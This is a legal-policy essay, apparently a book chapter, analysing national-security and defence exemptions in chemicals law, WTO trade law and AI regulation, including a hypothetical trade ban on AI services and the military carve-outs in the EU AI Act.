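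A broad defence exemption can also leave regulators with less information. In August 2025 the European Chemicals Agency decided not to assess eight sectors, including military uses and explosives, when it examined a proposed ban on PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals. Agence Europe's *ECHA has power to include all sectors in its assessment* (2025) reports that the campaign group ChemSec called this a "disaster" because the Commission would have to decide without complete information. A broad exemption can also disadvantage the armed forces. REACHLaw warned that regulators sometimes forget military uses because they assume the exemption covers them, and cited a draft restriction on the flame retardant decaBDE whose exceptions had omitted military aircraft.

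### Arguing before the ban: the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down very slowly, travel long distances and build up in living things. It has no general exemption for defence. Once members list a chemical for elimination or restriction, each may allow only the exemptions that come with the listing. A member can avoid these limits by refusing the listing altogether, normally within a year of receiving notice. That refusal is public and covers the whole chemical, so a government can't use it to quietly protect one military use while taking credit for the ban.

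A defence ministry therefore has to make its case early. A committee of experts from member countries first checks whether a proposed chemical meets the convention's criteria, then studies its risks. If the risks justify global action, the committee collects evidence on possible controls, including their costs and the availability of alternatives. At this stage a government can explain, for example, that an aircraft part has no substitute. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the conference of all members decides whether to list the chemical and which exemptions to allow. Most exemptions expire after five years unless the conference extends them, and a country that wants to use one has to put its name on a public register.

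The EU could loosen its own rules in REACH by itself, but doing the same for chemicals listed under the convention would break the treaty. Regulation 2026/2382 stays within this limit. It directs the Commission and member states to take "defence readiness" into account when they submit evidence to the expert committee, including how a ban would affect defence supply chains. It also lets a government leave sensitive military information out of certain reports, provided that it still meets the convention's reporting obligations.

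Sédou describes these changes as an attempt to weaken bans before they exist and to reveal less about them afterward. That may be right, but arguing for exemptions early has an advantage. A ministry seeking an exemption under REACH has to persuade only its own government, while one seeking an exemption under the Stockholm Convention needs a case that will withstand scrutiny by experts from countries with no stake in its weapons. The drawback is that if a military need is discovered after a chemical is listed, the only option is a request to the next conference.

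### Halons and the search for substitutes

Halons are gases that put out fires quickly without leaving a residue. Armed forces used them in tanks, ships and aircraft. In a tank's crew compartment, the system must stop a fuel explosion within about a quarter of a second, using a gas the crew can breathe afterward. Halons also destroy ozone. Halon 1301, the type most common in these fixed systems, destroys about ten times as much ozone as the same weight of CFC-11, the refrigerant scientists use as the benchmark.

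Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, developed countries stopped producing halons at the start of 1994. The protocol allowed further production only for "essential uses", which had to be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and only if neither an acceptable alternative nor enough recycled halon was available. In 1993 the parties decided that existing stocks would meet developed countries' essential needs for the following year. The armed forces could still use halons, but their supply was finite. The US Defense Department set up a reserve in Virginia and collected halons from equipment it was retiring.

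The EU went further and banned most uses of halons after 2003, except for a list of "critical uses", many of them military. In 2010 it set two kinds of deadline for the listed uses. After the "cut-off date", new equipment may not be designed to rely on halons for that use, and after the "end date", nobody may use halons for it at all. For fixed systems that protect the engines of military ground vehicles, the cut-off date was 2010 and the end date is 2035. For fixed systems that protect the crew, the dates are 2011 and 2040. A government can ask the Commission for more time in a specific case, but it must show that no feasible alternative exists.

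Armed forces knew the supply of halon would run out, so they had a reason to pay for research. The Pentagon ran a programme from 1997 to 2006 to find replacements for halon 1301 in aircraft. The US Navy put water-mist systems in the engine rooms of a new class of amphibious ships, and its Super Hornet fighters use a different gas and devices that flood a space with inert gas. Civil aviation has been slower in some respects, and most airliners still carry halon in their cargo holds.

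Several of the substitutes are hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in 2016 to phase down. Halons were also an easier case than most chemicals, because users could recycle the gas and use existing stocks while they looked for something better. Even so, the deadlines did more to change military equipment than a permanent exemption would have. A designer who knows that a material will be illegal in 2040 has a reason to leave it out of a vehicle that may still be in service then.

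### The American waiver

The main American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, has a much broader clause. Under section 22 (*National Defense Waiver* in the U.S. Code), the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall waive compliance with any provision" of the act if the president determines that national defence requires it. The agency cannot refuse or ask for evidence, and the section sets no time limit on the waiver.

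The section does require the agency to write down the basis for the waiver, and a judge may examine that record in private if it becomes relevant to a lawsuit. The agency must also announce the waiver in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, unless the president asks it not to, in which case it must inform the armed services committees of Congress.

There is no well-known case of a president using section 22, but the clause may still have been used, since the act allows secret waivers and the government publishes no count. The armed forces have also had less drastic options. Since 2016 the act has allowed the EPA to exempt particular uses from its restrictions if a ban would significantly disrupt national security, for a limited time and with conditions to protect health. When the agency banned the solvent trichloroethylene in December 2024, for example, it gave the Navy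 about ten years to find alternatives for certain work on its ships. Such an exemption is easier to defend in public than a presidential waiver, and it probably meets most military needs.

Presidents have been more willing to use similar powers under other environmental laws. The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years at a time if the technology to comply is not available and national security requires the exemption. In 2025 President Trump used this power for dozens of coal-fired power stations and a number of chemical plants. These were civilian businesses with civilian customers, but he claimed that the country's security depended on their output. A national-security exemption can therefore extend well beyond the armed forces when the person who invokes it also decides whether it applies.

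### What keeps an exemption narrow

An authority that wants the product is likely to judge an application more generously than one that doesn't. Germany's defence ministry both buys the products and decides the applications, although its own safety experts examine each file. France normally requires companies to apply to the environment minister as well as the defence minister, except in operational emergencies, according to *Defence exemption*, a guide by the consultancy EcoMundo. In Sweden, a defence inspectorate decides but must first consult the civil chemicals agency, according to the European Defence Agency's *Sweden*. Defence ministries can be strict too. Romania's has granted 33 applications and turned down ten for failing to meet its rules.

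A time limit on an exemption forces a review but doesn't guarantee a different decision. In the 1990s, former workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued the government, saying that the burning of toxic waste there had made them ill. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from any hazardous-waste rule that would require the government to disclose classified information. The law allows such exemptions for only one year at a time, but Clinton and later presidents renewed this one annually for decades. The halon deadlines have worked better, partly because engineers can redesign the equipment that uses halon, whereas the reason for secrecy at Groom Lake remained.

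Whether an exemption is granted also depends heavily on the evidence an applicant must supply. If a company only has to show that a substance is useful for defence, nearly every application will succeed, because armed forces only buy chemicals they have a use for. Showing that no substitute exists is much harder, and whether one exists can change as technology improves. The European code of conduct, the Stockholm Convention and the rules on halons all require some consideration of alternatives, but the new Article 2(3) does not. Whether a company has to look for a substitute therefore depends on national rules and on a voluntary code that the Commission has criticized for being too strict.

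Britain now has its own version of REACH, under which the defence secretary may exempt a whole category of people from several provisions at once, for an unlimited period, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. In practice, the ministry's own policy limits this power by calling for internal arrangements at least as good as the legal requirements, so far as is practicable. Outsiders have little means of checking whether the ministry follows this policy.

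Publishing data on exemptions is the least burdensome of these safeguards, and governments can do it without revealing much. Romania classifies its procedure for granting exemptions, yet its defence ministry publishes data on them and updates the page every January. On its website, the European Defence Agency invites all its members to state how many they have granted, but does not oblige them to. When Regulation 2026/2382 widened the exemption, it could have made such reporting compulsory but did not.

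## Security exceptions in trade law

Unlike REACH, the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT lets a government act without first getting permission. The GATT dates from 1947 and is now one of the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Governments have argued for decades about how far the article's words "which it considers necessary" let a state decide for itself whether the exception applies.

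A panel, normally of three people, hears a WTO complaint and writes a report. The report binds both sides once WTO members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless one side appeals. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government can therefore stop a report from taking effect by appealing, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void".

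### The clause and its relatives

Article XXI has three parts, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint alongside long extracts from the rulings:

- Part (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.
- Part (b) lets it take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", in three listed circumstances.
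- Part (c) lets it carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to keep the peace, for example by enforcing sanctions that the Security Council has ordered.

Part (b) is narrower than its opening words suggest. It covers only actions that (i) relate to uranium and other fissionable materials, (ii) relate to the arms trade or other trade that supplies a military establishment "directly or indirectly", or (iii) are taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The cases so far have depended on (iii). Part (a) has no such list, so it gives governments more freedom to keep secrets than part (b) gives them to block shipments.

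The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) repeats the clause almost word for word in Article 73. The agreement on services (GATS) has a version in Article XIV *bis*, but its military exception covers services that provision a military establishment and does not mention arms. Article XIV *bis* also requires governments to inform other members "to the fullest extent possible" about their security measures and when those measures end.

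Product safety standards fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which treats national security quite differently. Article 2.4 requires governments to base their product regulations on existing international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. This is the closest thing in trade law to a duty to harmonize. Article 2.2 forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, and it lists national security as one such objective, alongside health, safety and the environment. Because the article uses "necessary" without "it considers", a panel can examine whether a less restrictive regulation would have achieved the objective.

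The same agreement lets a government skip the usual advance notice of a new regulation if an urgent security problem arises, and it repeats the right to keep secrets. It does not cover the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases, so a defence ministry can order equipment to any standard it chooses. But it has no article corresponding to part (b) of the GATT's clause, only a line in the preamble about essential security. It is therefore unsettled whether a state can use Article XXI to excuse a breach of the technical barriers agreement. A panel could have decided this in a dispute about labels on goods from Hong Kong, because the complaint included a claim under Article 2.1 of that agreement, according to the European Commission's summary of the case. The panel found a breach of the GATT and did not address the other claims.

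### "Which it considers necessary"

The United States reads part (b) as entirely self-judging, so once a government invokes the clause, a panel may only record that it has done so. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) calls the scope of a country's essential security interests "an inherently political and subjective judgment" that belongs to each member. The European Union reads the clause as an ordinary defence that the defendant has to prove. Voon's *The Security Exception in WTO Law* explains that the EU thinks "which it considers" qualifies only the word "necessary", and that a panel may still ask whether the government could plausibly have thought its measure necessary.

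The grammar allows three readings. A state might decide for itself only whether its action is necessary. It might also decide what its essential security interests are. Or it might decide both of these and whether one of the listed circumstances exists, so that there is an emergency whenever the state says there is. The American position depends on the third reading.

The main objection to that reading is that a list cannot limit a government that decides for itself what the list means. The drafting history also supports this objection. American officials argued about the clause before they proposed it in July 1947, and those who wanted some outside review won a vote. When the Dutch delegate asked what the words meant, the American delegate replied that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". The drafters wanted to allow real security measures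 without letting countries use security as a pretext for protecting their industries.

Sweden tested the security exception in 1975 by limiting imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. It argued that a neutral country needed to be able to make its own footwear in a war. An army does need boots, but the same argument would work as well for food, cloth or steel. Other governments, which had high unemployment at the time, doubted that the quotas were justified. Sweden later dropped the quotas on leather and plastic shoes, and nobody ruled on the dispute.

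Such cases were rare. By 1987, according to a GATT note that Voon cites, members had discussed one measure under the military-supply circumstance and eight under the one for wars and emergencies. The Cato Institute describes more than seven decades of self-restraint, followed by a rapid spread of trade restrictions in the name of security. The United States says that its partners used to share its view, and there is some support for this. When the European Community, Canada and Australia stopped importing from Argentina during the Falklands war of 1982, they denied that they had to justify themselves to the GATT. Governments tend to favour self-judgement when they are defendants. When Ukraine sued Russia, Russia argued much as the United States does, while it was suing the United States over steel tariffs. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, reviews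 the disputes from 1949 onward and concludes that practice does not support an entirely self-judging reading. Practice hardly supports the opposite reading either, since members never agreed on an interpretation.

Newer treaties show how drafters write a clause they want to be self-judging. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets each country apply measures "that it considers necessary" for its essential security and lists no circumstances. The GATT's security exception does list circumstances, and the list would be pointless if the exception meant the same without it. The newer agreements are therefore better evidence against a shared understanding that the GATT exception is self-judging than for it, although the United States cites them in support.

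### The test in *Russia: Traffic in Transit*

No panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. In January 2016 Russia had closed its border with Ukraine to road and rail freight going from Ukraine to Kazakhstan. The freight had to go through Belarus instead, with special seals and registration cards, and from July Russia banned the transit of some goods altogether. Ukraine complained that these restrictions broke the GATT's rules on freedom of transit.

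Russia did not try to show that it had kept to those rules. It said that the panel had no jurisdiction. It also would not describe the emergency directly, because it did not want to disclose information. Instead, it asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour suffers unrest and loses control of its border. It then pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east.

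The panel reasoned in six steps, which Weiler and colleagues reproduce:

1. **Jurisdiction.** A tribunal decides for itself whether it may hear a case. The panel held that the circumstances listed in part (b) are matters of fact, so it could check whether one of them existed.
2. **An emergency.** The panel defined this as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels do not qualify unless they affect defence, military or public-order interests. Here the UN General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict by December 2016, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel held that it did not matter who was to blame.
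3. **Timing.** The state must have acted during the emergency. Russia had.
4. **The security interest.** A state generally defines its own essential interests, but it must do so in good faith, and may not simply relabel a commercial interest. The further the emergency is from war, the more precisely the state has to explain itself. The panel found Russia's hints "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so close to its border.
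5. **A plausible connection.** The measure must not be so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the state had adopted it for security. Restrictions on freight across a border affected by fighting passed easily.
6. **Necessity.** The panel left this entirely to Russia. It did not ask whether a lighter restriction would have worked.

Russia won, and neither side appealed. When WTO members adopted the report in April 2019, Russia praised the ruling, although it had denied the panel's authority. Ukraine also praised it, for establishing that panels could review such claims. The United States called the report seriously flawed and complained that the panel had built Russia's defence for it, since Russia had barely offered one.

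That complaint has some merit. A state that explains almost nothing can pass the test during a war, even one it started. But the first three steps still matter, because a government can more easily control what it says about its motives than make an emergency exist by declaring one.

### How later panels applied it

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began to show sports coverage that belonged to beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained under TRIPS that Saudi lawyers could not represent beIN in court and that Saudi prosecutors took no action against beoutQ.

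The 2020 panel adopted the test from the Russian case and accepted that there was an emergency. Japan had warned that it would be circular to treat the break in relations as proof of an emergency, since Saudi Arabia had itself made the break. The panel relied on the wider crisis as well. It also accepted protection from terrorism and extremism as an essential interest. It accepted the ban on lawyers because the ban was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris.

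Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ did not pass the plausibility step. Saudi prosecutors could have brought a case without any contact with Qataris, because FIFA, the Premier League and others whose broadcasts beoutQ had also pirated were offering evidence. The plausibility step can therefore catch a measure unrelated to the claimed threat, although this was an extreme example. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case. The two countries later reconciled, and in April 2022 Qatar ended the case without seeking adoption of the panel report, as the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records.

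The American cases were closer to ordinary trade policy. In 2018 the United States put extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under a law on imports that threaten national security. Nine governments complained, including China, the European Union, Canada and Norway. Panels reported on four of the complaints in December 2022. The report on China's complaint found that the United States had not acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022). Kobayashi (小林), in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a commentary on the Japanese trade ministry's website, points out that the panel required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity. The panel reached this view without expressly relying on either earlier ruling. Its standard seems stricter than the "heightened tension or crisis" that was enough in 2019.

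The other American case concerned a 2020 rule that goods made in Hong Kong had to be labelled "China". The United States introduced it after Beijing imposed a security law on the territory. Hong Kong is a WTO member in its own right, and every other member's goods carried the name of the place they came from, so the panel found discrimination. The United States argued that democracy and human rights in Hong Kong were among its essential security interests. The panel treated the listed circumstances as open to review and concluded that the United States had not shown an emergency (WTO, 2022). It accepted that the United States and others were highly concerned, but did not think relations had come close to breaking down.

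| Case | Was there an emergency? | Did the defence succeed? | What became of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit (2019) | Yes | Yes | Members adopted it |
| Saudi Arabia, lawyers (2020) | Yes | Yes | Appealed into the void, then dropped |
| Saudi Arabia, piracy (2020) | Yes | No | The same report |
| United States, steel and aluminium (2022) | No | No | Appealed into the void |
| United States, Hong Kong labels (2022) | No | No | Appealed into the void |

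The only panel report to take effect is the one that the defendant won. The United States said it would keep the labelling rule regardless of the panel's findings, according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). It announced its appeals in January 2023, and USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2023) sets out its reasons. The United States repeated that panels should not review security matters. It also argued that governments must be able to act to prevent a crisis, but that the panels would make them wait until relations had broken down. It asked whether it was supposed to take "more numerous and severe actions" to justify the one it had taken.

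This is a better argument than the one about jurisdiction. Saudi Arabia had strong evidence of an emergency because it had cut all ties with Qatar. The United States had much less, because it only required a label on some goods and kept trading. A government concerned about its legal position therefore has some reason to escalate. But a panel that accepted any preventive measure would also have to accept Sweden's import quota on footwear.

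### The American proposals and the price of a security measure

The United States said in January 2023 that it would seek an "authoritative interpretation" of the clause. This is a formal decision by WTO members on what a treaty means, and it would bind future panels. It requires approval by three-quarters of the members, though in practice the WTO nearly always waits for consensus.

The Biden administration proposed such an interpretation in December 2024, and the Trump administration did again in March 2026. A post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, compares them. Under the 2026 text, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel could only note in its report that the member had invoked the clause. The paper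 argues that litigation is futile anyway, because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks its security requires. This prediction has been right about the United States so far, but it supports the interpretation less well, because a ruling can embarrass a government or give it a reason to settle without forcing it to do anything.

In return, the 2024 paper offered countries harmed by a security measure the option of a "non-violation" complaint, which the GATT has allowed from the beginning. A country can bring one over a lost benefit even if no rule was broken. Suppose one country promises to lower its tariff on steel, a second country gives up something in exchange, and the first then blocks the second's steel for security reasons. The second country can argue that it has lost the benefit it bargained for, even if the measure was lawful. If the complaint succeeds, the first country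 may keep the measure but has to make a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", perhaps by lowering other tariffs. If the two sides can't agree, the WTO can let the second country withdraw trade benefits of equal value.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to judge the security claim. A government that believes in its measure pays for it, while one that was only protecting an industry may decide that the measure isn't worth the money. According to *Security of Steel Capacity* (2023), the United States made this offer after its appeals in the steel cases, when it invited Norway and Switzerland to bring non-violation complaints or accept mediation.

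Complainants have been reluctant to bring non-violation complaints. Voon notes that India, Mexico, Switzerland and Türkiye mentioned non-violation when they first challenged the steel tariffs, but left it out when they asked for panels. She doubts that such a complaint would always avoid the security clause, or even be available once a state had invoked the clause. The complainant also has to show that it could not reasonably have expected the measure, which gets harder as security tariffs become common.

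The remedy is weakest for the countries that need it most. After the United States imposed a full embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, a GATT panel considered whether Nicaragua might have a non-violation claim. It declined to rule, partly because the two countries had stopped trading, so permission to retaliate would have been worthless. Even when a small country can retaliate, doing so often hurts it more than its larger opponent.

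Intellectual property complicates matters further because WTO members had for years agreed not to bring non-violation complaints under TRIPS. According to the WTO's *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues* (2026), that moratorium was due to expire at the end of March 2026, and ministers sent the draft decision on it back to Geneva.

The blog post asks whether the Trump administration still regards non-violation complaints as the proper remedy. The security passage in the administration's 2026 paper does not mention them. Without that remedy, the interpretation would let a state break almost any trade rule without legal consequences.

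Other governments have given little sign of agreeing. When the members adopted the Russian report, the EU said a totally self-judging clause had no basis in the WTO agreements, and Canada, Mexico, Türkiye and Australia accepted that panels had some power of review. According to Third World Network, Brazil appears to have argued in more recent reform talks that the major economies' use of the security exception disrupts trade far more than special treatment for developing countries does.

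The WTO's ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but did not settle the question. According to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), they agreed on neither a declaration on reform nor a work plan. The Centre for European Reform (2026) attributes this to a dispute over electronic commerce, after which the United States refused to endorse the reform text, and says that the overlap between trade and security was barely discussed. The WTO's General Council tried again in May. Türkiye dropped its objection to extending a ban on customs duties on electronic commerce, but Brazil kept its own, and the decisions were postponed to July (Geneva Watch, *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting*, 2026).

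By early July, a large majority of developing countries were saying that the reform proposals lacked credibility (Kanth 2026, *Trade*). The American papers came first on the agenda for a 20 July meeting that had time for one or two submissions (Kanth 2026, *WTO*). An interpretation that needs the support of three-quarters of the members seems unlikely to be adopted soon.

### A ban on imported AI services

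Suppose a group of states agrees on a safety standard for frontier models and bans imports of AI services from any country that fails it, much as the proposed International AI Organization would use trade to enforce its rules. One country, Arden, has not adopted the standard, so its companies can no longer sell chatbots and coding agents online to customers in the group. Arden complains to the WTO.

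These are services, so GATS applies. Its basic rule forbids a member from treating one country's services worse than similar services from another, which the ban openly does. A group member that had promised to open its market in computer services would probably have broken that promise too.

The group would naturally defend its ban on safety grounds. Article XIV of GATS contains a general exception for measures necessary to protect life and health, among other aims. But a panel reviews whether the measure is necessary, and Arden would ask why the group had banned a whole country when it could have tested each model. A panel would also look for uneven treatment. In 2005 the United States lost a case about its ban on foreign internet gambling because it could not show that it applied the same ban to American companies taking bets on horse races. A group that overlooked failings by an ally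 or by its own companies would have a similar problem.

The group's lawyers would be tempted to use the security clause because it avoids those questions. The part of the clause on military supply does not help them much, since most of Arden's customers are offices and students, and the group is not keeping these services out of its own armies. The group would instead have to rely on there being an emergency in international relations.

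A general fear that Arden's models are dangerous would probably not justify a ban. The clause concerns relations between states, which might be friendly even if the danger were very great. Each member of the group would also have to defend its own ban, so a member with close ties to Arden would struggle even if another was close to war with it. A ban could be easier to defend if attackers used one of Arden's models to shut down a member's power grid and Arden then refused to help. That would be a crisis between the two states, and stopping the service would be a plausible response. The panel would not ask whether a narrower measure might have worked.

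This is awkward for a safety regime, which is meant to act before a disaster. The American complaint about the 2022 rulings applies more strongly here than it did to steel. Some newer treaties would help the group a little. RCEP, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement that includes China, Japan and Australia, adds protecting critical public infrastructure to the list of circumstances, so a party could ban a model that threatened its power grid without waiting for a crisis.

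Arden can use the same clauses to resist the standard. It needs a defence only when a treaty requires something of it. Trade law does not require a country to regulate AI, so Arden does not need a defence merely for having weak safety laws.

The most likely demand is for information. If the standard requires Arden to hand over test results, Arden can refuse on the grounds that its armed forces use the same model and the results would reveal what the model can do in war. For a dual-use model, that claim may well be true. Part (a) of the clause protects the refusal and does not limit it to listed circumstances. But the right to withhold information does not entitle Arden to sell its services, and the group could treat missing results as a failure to meet the standard.

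Arden might also write its own rules for products that contain AI, such as cars or medical devices, and reject products that meet the common standard. The group would complain that Arden had ignored an international standard, in breach of Article 2.4 of the technical barriers agreement. Arden could say that the standard was inappropriate for reasons of national security, and a panel would review that claim. Or it could invoke Article XXI, if that article applies, and argue that its carmakers indirectly supply its army.

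The clause would help Arden more if negotiators copied it into the safety agreement itself, as they often do with familiar wording, and Arden then joined. Arden could claim that any rule on a model its army used interfered with "the supply of services as carried out directly or indirectly" to provision a military establishment. Most frontier models would fit that description once a defence ministry subscribed to them.

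| Action | On the panels' reading | On the American reading |
|---|---|---|
| The group bans Arden's services as a precaution | Probably not defensible as security | Defensible |
| The group bans them after a grave attack | Probably defensible | Defensible |
| Arden withholds its test results | Probably defensible, though no panel has ruled on part (a) | Defensible |
| Arden rejects the common standard for AI products | Uncertain | Defensible, if Article XXI applies |

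On the American reading, either side would nearly always win by invoking the security exception, so trade law would neither stop the ban nor help the group spread its standard. On the panels' reading, the exception would succeed in some cases and fail in others. But a panel's report would matter only if the loser could not block it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The EU, China, Japan and a number of other members, but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, so a ruling between two of them could be binding.

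That leaves compensation. Arden could bring a non-violation complaint under GATS if the group's members had made specific promises about computer services and it could reasonably have expected to benefit from them. Suppose that it sold the group $3 billion of AI services a year before the ban and $0.5 billion afterward, through uses the ban did not reach. Its loss would be:

$3 billion − $0.5 billion = $2.5 billion a year

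If Arden won, the group would have to offer trade benefits worth about that much or let Arden withdraw benefits of the same value. The group could accept this if it really believed the models were dangerous. But the ban is also meant to give Arden an incentive to adopt the standard, and the more the group compensates Arden, the weaker that incentive becomes.

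## How AI laws exclude military and national-security uses

AI laws usually exclude military work based on its purpose. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed of these laws, excludes systems used for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs them. The Act therefore does not cover a company's analysis of satellite pictures for an army, but it may cover the army's own use of software to rank applicants for a civilian office job.

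Purpose is an awkward basis for a rule, but there are few alternatives for software. An aircraft has a registration and a reactor has a site, but a copy of an AI model has neither. The function test for state aircraft has a similar weakness, but an aircraft makes only one flight at a time, while a general-purpose model can draft a hospital's letters and summarize an army's intelligence reports simultaneously.

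### What "exclusively" does

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as somebody places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current text. Placing on the market means supplying a system in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it to its first user, or starting to use one's own. The test applies to each of these acts separately, so the Act can cover a company's sale of a system but not an army's use of it.

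The preamble works through the mixed cases in *Recital 24*, which the Future of Life Institute reprints:

| Situation | Supplier | User |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to the armed forces | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| A company sells one system to the armed forces and the police | Must comply | Police must comply; armed forces are outside |
| The armed forces adopt a system sold for civilian use | Must comply | Outside the Act |
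| The police borrow a system made for the armed forces | Outside the Act when it made the sale | Police must ensure that the system complies, however short the loan |

The word "exclusively" therefore restricts suppliers much more than armed forces. Without it, a company could exempt a product from the Act by finding one military customer, even though the product would be just as risky for everyone else. Regulators can check a supplier's claim of exclusively military use against its own instructions, sales materials and technical documents, because the Act uses these to define a system's intended purpose. A company that advertises to police forces can't easily claim to serve only the army. But if a supplier's only customer is a defence ministry with a classified contract, outsiders will have no such documents to read.

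The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) state that the Act always covers police work. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. A company that runs the same cameras to gather intelligence for a national agency needs no approval under the Act.

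The scope of the exemption depends largely on where national security ends and ordinary public security begins. The guidelines use the definition of the EU's Court of Justice, under which national security concerns activities that could seriously destabilize a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. It doesn't cover road safety or the running of the courts. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that EU law defines public security in much the same terms. The Court separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is, which a supplier can't know when it puts a product on sale. The line can also be hard to locate once a system is in use. If an intelligence agency sets up facial recognition around a summit after a credible bomb threat, and is still running it a month later to catch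 pickpockets, the Act began to apply at some point during that month, but no one could say exactly when.

### How the clause took shape

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as recorded in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) by ECNL, a European organization that works on law affecting civil society. The member states added an exclusion for national security later that year, while Slovenia chaired their negotiations. They had tried to put similar wording into a regulation on privacy in electronic communications, which never became law. The European Parliament's own position kept the narrower military exclusion, but Parliament accepted the national-security exclusion in the final talks on the AI Act.

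The final clause covers more subjects than the first draft, but it is stricter about systems that change hands. The first draft's wording, "developed or used", could arguably have kept a system developed only for an army exempt after the police took it over. The negotiators dropped "developed" and tied the exclusion to supply and use, so a system's military origin does not by itself keep it exempt.

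The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 but did not change Article 2(3). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes to Article 2 concern how the Act fits with product-safety and data-protection law. The regulation also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and border control. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Defence ministries had less to gain from amending the AI Act than from changes to the EU's chemicals law, because the Act already excluded their use of AI for defence.

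### The dispute over the Court's rulings

Vogiatzoglou argues that the national-security part of the clause conflicts with earlier rulings of the Court of Justice, mainly *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep data on their customers. The governments argued that national security was their responsibility alone. The Court held that this was true only of activities the state carried out itself. When a government imposed duties on private companies, EU law applied and the Court could review the measure. The AI Act does not make this distinction, because it excludes national-security work "regardless of the type of entity" that does it. In Vogiatzoglou's view, the Court's case law ranks above the Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

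In Recital 24, the legislators reply that national security remains each member state's sole responsibility under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and that it has its own operational needs and national rules. This reply is weak by itself, since the governments relied on the same article in 2020 and lost.

In its 2020 judgment, the Court was interpreting the 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications, which it contrasted with a 1995 data-protection directive. The 1995 directive excluded state security in general terms, without distinguishing between public and private bodies, and in 2006 the Court accepted that it did not cover airlines handing passenger data to the American authorities. The AI Act's clause looks much more like the 1995 text, so the exclusion would probably survive a legal challenge. EU legislators can generally decide how far a regulation extends,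 and a challenger would have to find a higher rule that obliged them to regulate intelligence contractors' AI.

The rulings still limit what governments can do with the exclusion. Other EU laws, most importantly data-protection law, continue to apply. A phone company must obey that law when it hands over records that an intelligence agency's system depends on. Because the Court has defined national security, a government can't place a system outside the Act merely by using the phrase. But someone has to bring a case before a court can enforce these limits, and people rarely know that an intelligence system has processed their data. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several European governments used against phones, as a warning of how broadly states may invoke national security.

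### Two carve-outs in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It treats national security differently from national defence (Council of Europe, 2024).

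Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to its national-security interests, but it may choose to. If it doesn't, the activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. These duties mostly repeat obligations that states already have. Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention, with no conditions. The drafters had little choice, since the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from the Council's work in the same words.

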